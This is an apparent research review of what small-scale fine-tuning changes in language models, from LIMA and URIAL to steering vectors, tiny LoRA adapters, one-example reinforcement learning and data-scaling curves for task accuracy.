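Fine-tuning on the same OpenThoughts traces produced scores 16 points apart depending on whether the test questions also had the extra text. Unrelated personas worked about as well as related ones, so the benefit can't come from useful information in the personas. The researchers suggest that irrelevant text stops the model from learning shortcuts based on the questions' wording.

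With LIMO's examples, adding text in training alone did as well on average as adding it in both places, so the averages don't support their claim that these examples show the same pattern more weakly. The best result, 76.7% on AIME24 and 70.0% on AIME 2025, comes from one of 32 combinations, with a single attempt at each problem, so luck probably contributed to it. The large drop when the text appeared only in training is more convincing, because it occurred with all three kinds of persona. A model can evidently learn to depend on features of the prompt that have nothing to do with reasoning.

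### Choosing examples for instruction following

For ordinary assistants, researchers have mostly compared rules for picking examples from a large pool. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca examples from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 preferred the answers of LLaMA models trained on these examples to those of models trained on the full set or on 9,000 random examples. Three people also compared answers to 160 prompts. By majority vote, they preferred the model trained on the selected examples 63 times and the full-data model 33 times, with 64 ties, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

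The 7-billion-weight model still scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when fine-tuned on the full set (40.9%) than on the highly graded subset (38.8%). Quantity also still mattered among highly graded examples, since 9,000 worked better than 3,000 or 6,000.

Zhao and colleagues beat LIMA's data with the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses, which are much easier to select. Most of these responses had a grade of 3.5, so the AlpaGasus filter would have removed them. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

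| 1,000 examples from Alpaca | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grades | 2.69% | 4.87% | 4.91% |
| Longest responses | 3.16% | 4.80% | 7.13% |
| Longest responses, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 6.00% | 8.44% | 11.74% |

The length of an example seems to be a rough sign of something else, perhaps detail or organisation. To test whether GPT-4, the judge, simply likes long answers, the team stopped the models trained on the full set or on highly graded examples from ending an answer before 150 tokens. This made their answers about as long as those of the model trained on the longest examples, but GPT-4 still preferred that model. In a separate test, people told to ignore length preferred it to the full-data model in 71% of 425 comparisons. Training on the rewritten responses also nearly doubled the Llama-2-7B win rate, while the model's answers became slightly shorter.

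The best selection rule also depends on the pool of examples. Zhao and colleagues consider Evol-Instruct, which has 70,000 examples, a better pool than Alpaca. Models trained on its highly graded examples scored 4.32%, and models trained on its longest examples scored 4.09%, though the latter kept a small lead in direct comparisons. The team suggests that even imperfect grading will select good examples from a better pool.

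Lv, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RAISE*, found a similar limit with Tulu3, another high-quality collection. Their own method, RAISE, learns which examples to use at each stage of training, based on how the examples affect the model's performance on a small set of questions like those in the final test. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average results on MMLU, GSM8K and two other question-answering tests.

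| Data from Tulu3 | Average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 42.6% |
| 1%, random | 58.3% | 44.6% |
| 1%, highest grades | 58.3% | 44.6% |
| 1%, RAISE | 59.7% | 48.6% |
| 5%, random | 59.9% | 49.7% |
| 5%, highest grades | 59.8% | 46.6% |
| 5%, RAISE | 62.8% | 58.8% |
| All | 61.5% | 54.7% |

Selecting examples by grade did no better here than choosing them at random, and no method matched the full dataset with 1% of the data. On Alpaca, however, a smaller Llama model scored 54.2% after training on a random 1% of the examples and 54.3% after training on all of them. Lv and colleagues conclude that the "less is more" effect is weaker when most of the examples are already good.

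The contrast arises partly because the Alpaca average leaves out GSM8K. On Tulu3, GSM8K accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between a random 1% and the full dataset, while both scored 63.5% on MMLU. The extra data mostly improved the model's mathematics, and RAISE, which used mathematics questions to guide its selection, gained the most there from a small share of the data.

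## What does a small amount of fine-tuning change in the model?

Experiments with different training sets show which examples work, but not how they change the model. To study that, researchers have compared a model's predictions before and after training. They have also tried to get the same behaviour from the original model with a much smaller intervention, such as a prompt, a fixed opening word or a change to a handful of weights. If the smaller intervention works, the model probably had most of the ability already. Many of these experiments use reinforcement learning or far more than a thousand examples, so not all of the results apply to LIMA, s1 and LIMO.

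### Which words change?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version one token at a time. They had the chat model answer a prompt, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the chat model's answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

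Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Results were similar for two other pairs of models in which the assistant had only supervised fine-tuning. The shifted tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Here", "sorry" and "Remember", and they were more common near the start of an answer. Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer, the base model ranked the key word, "Chihuahua", first, and it could write the answer itself when given the opening "Thank you for asking! The".

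Lin and colleagues take this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It is good evidence that the facts came from pretraining, but weaker evidence of how much fine-tuning changed the model's decisions. The base model was always continuing the chat model's text, which it might never have produced on its own. Most tokens in fluent text are also easy to predict, and a simple percentage gives "the" as much weight as a "cannot" that turns an answer into a refusal.

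### Following instructions with little or no training

If fine-tuning mostly changes style, a prompt might be enough to produce the same changes. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt that describes a helpful and responsible assistant and gives three fixed examples. The answers in these examples restate the question in a friendly way, list the details and end with a short summary. One of them, responding to a question about torturing a friend who stole money, offers comfort and practical suggestions and clearly states the ethical problem.

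The table shows average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for answers to 1,000 prompts. OpenAI models rated the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Official instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL does not change the weights, so these base models could already write such answers, given about a thousand tokens of guidance. But several of the six ratings reward the style that the prompt demonstrates, and Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and tasks for agents may still need fine-tuning. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL with more base models on MT-Bench. URIAL was competitive on the first exchange of a conversation, but it matched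 the official instruct version only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both from the original study. It did significantly worse on the second exchange, perhaps because the prompt contains no conversations with more than one exchange. LIMA had a similar weakness until its developers added 30 dialogues to its training data.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested three alternatives to the usual training. First, they fine-tuned two base models on LIMA's responses with the instructions deleted. Second, they fine-tuned on a single kind of task. Third, they skipped training and applied three hand-written rules that gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, penalise repetition, and adjust the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. A GPT-based judge compared each result with the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA in the normal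 way, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

| Change to the base model | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Training on LIMA's responses alone | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Training on school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Training on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
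| Training on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three rules, no training | 24.4% | – |

A model trained only to write poems would still write a recipe or a biography on request, so the link between a request and a suitable response must come mostly from pretraining. In a separate test that supports this, Hewitt and colleagues measured how often a model gives the response written for an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction. The Llama-2 base model did so 80.4% of the time, and the version fine-tuned on LIMA 77.4%. The base model could already match responses to requests, but it gave other kinds of text a higher probability than either response.

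OLMo's developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining, so hidden instruction tuning is less likely to explain that model's results. Judging by the lower win rates, ordinary fine-tuning still improves answers a lot. A model that wins 24% of comparisons follows instructions to some extent, but it usually gives the worse answer. Fine-tuning on chess games barely helped either model, so not just any fine-tuning will work.

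### Does reasoning change more than chat style?

In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the token comparison with DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight r1-distill. They counted a disagreement whenever r1-distill's token was not the other model's first choice. Disagreement between an ordinary instruct model and its base model fell as the response went on and stayed low. Disagreement between r1-distill and a 1.5-billion-weight base or instruct model fell to about 20% of tokens, then climbed back to about 30% and stayed there. They conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following.

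The contrast with Lin and colleagues' 7.8% is smaller than it looks, because that figure leaves out the marginal positions. By the stricter standard, which counts them, their chat model disagreed with its base model at 22.3% of positions. Model size also complicates the comparison, because r1-distill is about 20 times larger than the models it was compared with. Size can't explain all of the disagreement, since a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on similar traces agreed closely with r1-distill from the start. But without a comparison with the 32-billion-weight base model, we can't tell how much of the 30% came from fine-tuning.

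The disagreements were most common at the beginnings of sentences, where the rate was around 40%, and fell to about 15% within a few tokens. Typical examples were "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". As well as affecting style, these words often determine whether the next sentence continues an argument, checks it or drops it. A model can also learn the words without learning when to use them, as it did in the experiment with shuffled traces.

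Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to separate the reasoning steps from their timing. They sorted sentences from a reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activity. The base model then solved new problems while the reasoning model ran alongside. Wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the reasoning model's internal activity determined which vector to add.

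The table gives results on MATH500 for three reasoning models that all started from Qwen2.5-32B.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12% |
| r1-distill | Supervised fine-tuning | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23% |
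| QwQ | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 23% |

Across four model sizes and three mathematics tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, usually by steering 5% to 12% of tokens. For models trained by supervised fine-tuning, the paper reports 11%, though the twelve results it lists average about 8%. Steering the base model with random vectors gave worse results than not steering it, so the gains depended on which vectors were used.

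Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, while imitating a teacher also teaches it new steps. This is evidence against the claim that s1 and LIMO only activated an existing ability, because both used supervised fine-tuning on traces from stronger models. The evidence isn't conclusive, because r1-distill had about 800 times as many examples as s1. The low recovery may also reflect a weakness in the steering method, as the paper acknowledges. Even the 76% recovery relied on a trained reasoning model to choose when to intervene, and good timing may be a large part of reasoning well.

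### Fixing the first two tokens

In October 2026, Wang, Dravid and colleagues reported a much simpler intervention in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They supplied the first two tokens of every response and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks, and the second was "Okay". These tokens raised the model's MATH-500 score from 42% to 78%, while a version trained by reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" and a comma raised the score from 72% to 87%.

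To find these openings, the team took 20 that the model was already likely to write and picked the one after which its repeated answers agreed most often. They did not use the correct answers. Reinforcement learning made the same openings more likely, raising the probability of Olmo's from 14% to 65%. After the first two tokens, the trained and untrained models made similar predictions when given the same text to continue. Olmo's average response grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but the opening still helped when the team cut all responses to the same length.

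"Okay" contains no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve these problems. But the ability may not have come from ordinary text. Olmo's developers had included reasoning traces written by other models in mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, and 83% of those traces began with "Okay". The opening worked because the training data had paired it with careful reasoning. Wang and colleagues showed this by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of the data and retraining the model from an earlier checkpoint. With "Chicken" as the opening, the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, while a model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4%.

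They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B. Results from older base models are also modest. In *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, Wang, Ma and Xu (2026) adjusted the internal activity of models pretrained on general text until a classifier labelled it as typical of a chain of thought. Mistral-7B's GSM8K score rose only from 11.3% to 18.2%. The methods are too different to compare directly, but together the results suggest that large latent gains depend on what developers put into pretraining. When a thousand examples bring out long reasoning in a recent model, the model may have already learned it from similar traces earlier in training.

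An opening word does not always recover this much. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested several interventions on Qwen3-4B-Base in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), using 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| Intervention | Problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
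| Use the trained model's first choice wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% |
| Use the model trained by reinforcement learning throughout | 19.3% |

Opening with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Using the trained model's choices for only 4% of the tokens recovered about 90%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices. Wang and colleagues' opening also brought Qwen3-14B level with its trained counterpart on AIME24, so harder problems can't fully explain why the opening recovered so much less here than in their study. The two studies also differed in model size, training method and length limits.

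The 4% figure can easily mislead because responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so about 250 tokens per problem came from a trained model that could see the whole solution so far. Each of those tokens also affected everything after it, and responses grew to nearly twice their original length. The share of tokens measures how often the trained model's choices were used, but a count in bits would better measure how much information they carried.

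### How few weights are enough?

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the add-on used in LoRA until it contained only a few trainable numbers. Their method, TinyLoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition of W and capture its strongest directions. The matrices P₁ to Pᵤ are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share.

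Training 13 such numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. The size of the gain is uncertain because another table in the paper gives the untrained model's score as 88.2%. From that baseline, the gain with 13 numbers would be less than 4 points. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six mathematics tests, including GSM8K, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 55.2% when every weight was trained.

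Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, two more than the instruction "Let's think step by step". That is too little space to hold much mathematics, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that it had the knowledge and that training mostly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, so the number needed also depends on the model.

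Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few trained parameters. It reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues plausibly suggest that it needs more parameters because the model has to learn to predict every token of someone else's solution, including wording that has nothing to do with getting the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from whether each of its own attempts succeeded.

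Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) ran a similar experiment, with a setup much closer to that of s1, in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces used to train s1.1, once by updating all the model's weights and once by training only a rank-1 LoRA. This is the smallest standard LoRA add-on, with less than 0.03% as many weights as the model.

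| Test | Before training | Small add-on | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

Some components of the add-on responded mainly to particular features of the text, such as the word "Wait" or single-letter variables. Changes in the middle and later layers affected the model's predictions most.

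For a model of this size, 0.03% is nearly 10 million numbers, or about 20 megabytes at 16 bits each. Memorising the training set's roughly 10 million tokens would take only about 1.25 megabytes, at the usual loss of around one bit per token. The add-on therefore had ample room for anything the model could learn from the traces, so its success doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. It is much weaker evidence for a latent ability than the result with 13 numbers.

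### Training on a single problem

Fine-tuning can work with very few examples, just as it can with very few trained weights. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one mathematics problem. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems that included this one. Nearly every problem they tried gave a gain of at least 30%, except those that the model could hardly ever solve. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology.

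In one of the most effective problems, the model has to find the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The base model could already do almost all of it. In 128 attempts, 58% of its answers were 12.7, the right value to one decimal place. Training rewarded the answer 12.8, which is slightly wrong. So the model can't have improved by learning how to solve this problem.

Training on one problem also gives the model a lot of practice. The model attempted the problem 1,024 times at each step, or over 1.4 million times by step 1,400. Its score on the training problem levelled off within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept rising long after that. In s1 and LIMO, by contrast, the model trained repeatedly on fixed solutions it had not written.

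Some of the gain had little to do with mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that training the model to give more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised its MATH500 score by 27.4 points. They attribute part of the improvement from reinforcement learning, including on the full training set, to better formatting. The base model could evidently do better than its 36.0% score suggested. This is strong evidence of a latent ability, but partly because the model was failing at something superficial.

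### A small change that works may not be the change that happened

A small intervention can be enough to bring a base model up to a fine-tuned model's score, but fine-tuning may have changed the model differently or in additional ways. URIAL, training on responses alone, training on poems, and a set of three rules all got base models to follow instructions to some degree, and they can't all have made the same change as training on LIMA's examples.

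Models with similar scores can also differ in the range of solutions they try. Zhang and colleagues' base model, using a few tokens borrowed from the model trained with reinforcement learning, nearly matched the trained model when each had one attempt per problem. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of solutions that the trained model tried, while the base model with borrowed tokens kept much of its original range.

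Fine-tuning can also damage knowledge. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with the URIAL prompt correctly gave the new name, while the official instruct version said it had not changed. Lin and colleagues also cite a 13-billion-weight Llama model whose score on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, fell from 42.5% to 30.3% after fine-tuning on an instruction dataset. A comparison that only measures how much of the improvement a prompt can recover would miss such losses.

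The most direct evidence of a further change comes from a model's internal activity. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. They ran reasoning traces through the Llama-3.1-8B base model and averaged its internal activity shortly before each point of backtracking. Subtracting its average activity elsewhere gave them a steering vector. Adding this vector to a version of the model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces made it backtrack much more often. Neither this vector nor one taken from the fine-tuned model had that effect on the base model.

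The base model therefore already represented something relevant to backtracking, but did not use it to backtrack. Fine-tuning seems to have connected this existing signal to a new behaviour. The vector explains only part of the mechanism, since the fine-tuned model sometimes backtracked when the signal was absent and did not always backtrack when it was present. DeepSeek used far more than a thousand examples, so a smaller set might change less. In this case, part of the ability was already in the base model and part was new, and a test score alone could not have distinguished the two.

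## Does accuracy on a task stop improving after 1,000 examples?

In most studies that mark answers right or wrong, accuracy keeps rising well past 1,000 examples, although each new example tends to add less than the one before. Zhou and colleagues increased the number of Stack Exchange training examples from 2,000 to 32,000, and ChatGPT's grades for the models' answers stayed roughly level. But ChatGPT graded presentation as well as content, so accuracy could have improved without changing the grades much.

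### Imitating ChatGPT

In 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) on GPT-2 and on LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights. They collected about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. Their training sets ranged from 300,000 tokens, less than half the size of LIMA's, to 150 million.

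Crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, none about programming. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Adding more training data soon stopped improving these ratings. On tests of general knowledge, factual question answering and programming, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse.

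The models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens and 81% after 150 million. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% with the first 20 million tokens. In one example, an imitation model explained a machine-learning method with an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the explanation was completely wrong.

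Narrower training worked better. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers written by ChatGPT | 22% | 27% |

These differences may not reflect knowledge alone. The test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a short reference answer, so a chatty reply could contain the right name and still be marked wrong. The 6,000 short answers may have helped partly by teaching the model to reply with just a name or a date.

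Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, which agrees with the superficial alignment hypothesis. But they reject the idea that a good style shows that the model has those abilities.

### Accuracy from 100 to 10,000 examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured how accuracy on particular tasks changes with the number of examples. They divide the hypothesis into three claims:

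- A model learns its knowledge entirely during pretraining.
- Later training is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities.
- A small number of examples can saturate performance on a task, so that further examples would not help.

This version is stronger than the original. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely" and inferred that a small set could tune a model "sufficiently", which allows that more examples could help.

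The team fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. They avoided instruct models, which had probably already trained on similar tasks. For the smaller models they used sets of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, as far as each dataset allowed, and made three passes through each set. They then fitted the results with a power law,

P = aD^(1/b)

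where P is accuracy in percent and D is the number of examples. The constant a is the accuracy that the formula gives for a single example, and a larger b means a flatter curve. Ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by 10^(1/b), whatever the starting point. The table gives this factor for each task, calculated from the fitted values of b.

| Task and test | Examples available | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
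|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7,500 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.52 |
| Questions that combine two facts (SubQA) | 2,700 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.28 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 10,000 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.38 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), trained on Conifer | 5,000 | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), trained on Dolly | 15,000 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 |

For Llama-3-8B on school mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66, which gives:

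- 100 examples: 19.47 × 100^(1/7.66) ≈ 36%
- 1,000 examples: 19.47 × 1,000^(1/7.66) ≈ 48%
- 7,500 examples: 19.47 × 7,500^(1/7.66) ≈ 62%

The last step adds about 14 points, slightly more than the step from 100 to 1,000, but it takes 6,500 extra examples rather than 900. These percentages come from the fitted curve, which at 1,000 examples is close to the 46.5% the team measured.

The curve reaches 100% at about 278,000 examples and 118% at a million, so real accuracy must fall below it before a million. It also gives 0% for a model with no fine-tuning, whatever that model can do. Even within the measured range, other formulas would fit almost as well. If accuracy rose by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in examples, a line through the values at 100 and 7,500 would give 50% at 1,000 instead of 48%. The study is therefore much better evidence that accuracy kept rising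 than that it follows a power law.

Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the rise, because the team saw a similar trend on GSM1k, a separate test they used to check for memorisation. But the models given more examples also trained for longer, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra updates to their weights. With three passes over the data and the batch sizes the team used, 100 examples gave 150 updates, 1,000 gave 375 and 7,500 gave about 1,400.

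In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tested this with larger datasets. They trained two models with 8 billion weights on data from business customers, and compared repeated passes through 5,000 examples with half as many passes through 10,000. The larger set gave a lower loss on held-out text in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 16%. New examples therefore seem to help more than repeating old ones. This evidence is limited because it rests on loss, and in another of their experiments extra passes raised the loss without lowering the judged quality of the answers.

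### Why a judge can prefer the wrong answer

LIMA's main evidence was judges' preferences between models' answers. To see how well such preferences reflect accuracy, Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. GPT-4o then compared the two models' answers, using the LIMA study's instructions for judges.

| Test | Correct: LIMA examples | Correct: task examples | Judge prefers LIMA version | Judge prefers task version | Neither |
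|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| Questions that combine two facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On mathematics, the judge preferred the LIMA version on all but 15.6% of the questions, although that version was usually wrong. The task version must have been right and the LIMA version wrong on at least 31.8% of the questions, so the judge preferred a wrong answer to a correct one on at least 16%. The mathematics examples taught the task version to answer tersely, in short sub-questions and calculations, which probably looked worse to the judge than a conversational explanation. Preferences don't always mislead, since on the other test the judge favoured the more accurate model.

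Other tests also suggest that style strongly influences judges. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that the preferences of model judges did not correlate with concrete measures of knowledge, safety or instruction following. They also found that the success of supervised fine-tuning depended mainly on the amount of data and the diversity of its prompts.

Raghavendra and colleagues' comparison provides little evidence about the effect of quantity, because both of their training sets had 1,000 examples. It does show that examples good enough to make a model an assistant may leave it well short of the mathematical performance it could reach, since 1,000 examples of the right kind roughly tripled the score.

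### Which mistakes disappear first?

The team also examined the wrong answers from Llama-3 models that had no fine-tuning or were fine-tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples or the full training set. GPT-4o checked each wrong answer for format and reasoning errors, and also checked the mathematics answers for arithmetic errors. An answer could contain more than one kind of error. In mathematics, the correct format was a series of sub-questions with their answers, then a marker, then the final result.

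Format errors fell sharply with the first 100 examples and changed little after that. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. A model trained on 100 examples could therefore seem to have learned the task because its answers were correctly formatted, even though most of them were still wrong.

Raghavendra and colleagues also report that the number of wrong answers across these models correlated more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors. For the smaller Llama-3 model on mathematics, the squared correlation was 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for format errors. The timing of the improvements is more convincing evidence. The correlations add little to it, because they cover only a few versions of each model and most wrong answers probably contain some reasoning error anyway.

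It is harder to say whether the fall in reasoning errors came from a new ability. The team write that the models may have improved their reasoning or learned to apply it effectively. They gave the models no worked examples in the prompt, so the scores before fine-tuning may understate what the base models could do. Testing the base models with several worked examples would have shown how much of the gain prompting alone could produce.

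Raghavendra's later summary, *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, reports that a small amount of fine-tuning teaches a model the style of multi-step reasoning, but its reasoning is often still wrong. Further fine-tuning helps, but the extra data is expensive relative to the improvement.

### Teaching the model new facts

To test the claim about knowledge, the team collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. They wrote a direct question and a two-step question about each. For example, one direct question asks which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The two-step version asks who that artist's father is, so the model has to combine the news with something it probably learned in pretraining.

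One experiment compared the base model with a version first fine-tuned on 2,700 older questions, many of which required two steps. Each model then received the news through further fine-tuning or in the prompt.

| How the model received the news | Base model: direct | Base model: two-step | Reasoning-trained: direct | Reasoning-trained: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
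| Fine-tuning on the events | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| Event included in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning helps a model both to learn new facts and to use them. Their results support the claim about using facts better than the claim about learning them. Fine-tuning on the news raised two-step accuracy by 25 points for the base model and 28 points for the reasoning-trained one, a difference that could easily be chance with only 100 questions. The reasoning-trained model's lead after fine-tuning was mostly one it already had. When the news was in the prompt, however, its two-step accuracy rose by 44 points, compared with 22 for the base model.

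The starting score of 32% on the direct questions is also oddly high for a model that had not seen the news, so some answers must have been easy to guess or already in its pretraining data.

The experiment refutes the claim that a model learns its knowledge *entirely* in pretraining, since fine-tuning taught it some of the news. But 100 facts are a tiny addition to what a model already knows, so the result is consistent with its knowledge coming "almost entirely" from pretraining.

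### Other abilities and newer models

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar difference between conversation and skill in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 to 33 billion weights on fractions of three datasets, ranging from 1/256 of each dataset to all of it. Conversational ability appeared with roughly a thousand examples and then improved slowly. Mathematics kept improving as the data grew. Programming improved steadily only in the largest model, perhaps because the training examples differed from the test problems.

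The main evidence that accuracy stops improving comes from *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025), which compared random training sets of 1,000 and 20,000 examples on three base models of about 7 billion weights each. The larger sets gave no consistent advantage in accuracy. However, the researchers tested each model on a wide range of benchmarks, many of which had little to do with its training data. Twenty thousand programming examples could improve a model's programming without consistently raising its accuracy on tests of knowledge and mathematics. This is good evidence against adding data indiscriminately, but it doesn't show that a particular skill stops improving at 1,000 examples.

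Training newer models on more examples of a task still improves their performance on that task, though by varying amounts. O'Neill and colleagues increased the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000 for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. The loss fell by about 20% on one task and 8% on another, with little difference between model sizes.

Two studies from October 2026 used the same 35-billion-weight Qwen3.6 model. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained it on up to 110,000 professional tasks that a stronger model had carried out. Its Elo rating, which is based on pairwise comparisons of finished work, rose from 879 to 1,326 with the first 5,000 tasks and to 1,565 with all 110,000. In *Vela* (2026), its score on a benchmark about user behaviour rose from 51.5 to 59.2 with 4,700 examples and to 63.0 with 75,000. In both studies, about two-thirds of the gain came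 from roughly the first 5,000 examples.

The *WorkFactory* curve was nearly flat by the end of its range. The last 35,000 tasks added only 13 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 52% of comparisons. But the score on a second test still rose from 58.8 to 62.4 between 50,000 and 110,000 tasks. A model judged the work in the main test, so the Elo ratings may partly reflect presentation.

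The training also changed how many turns the model took per task. The average was 25 before fine-tuning, 163 after training on 2,000 tasks and 86 after training on all 110,000. The model seems to have learned to keep working from the smaller set and to finish efficiently from the larger one. Even the smaller set contained a lot of text, because the average demonstration had about 136,000 tokens. Five thousand such demonstrations would contain roughly 900 times as many tokens as LIMA's whole training set.

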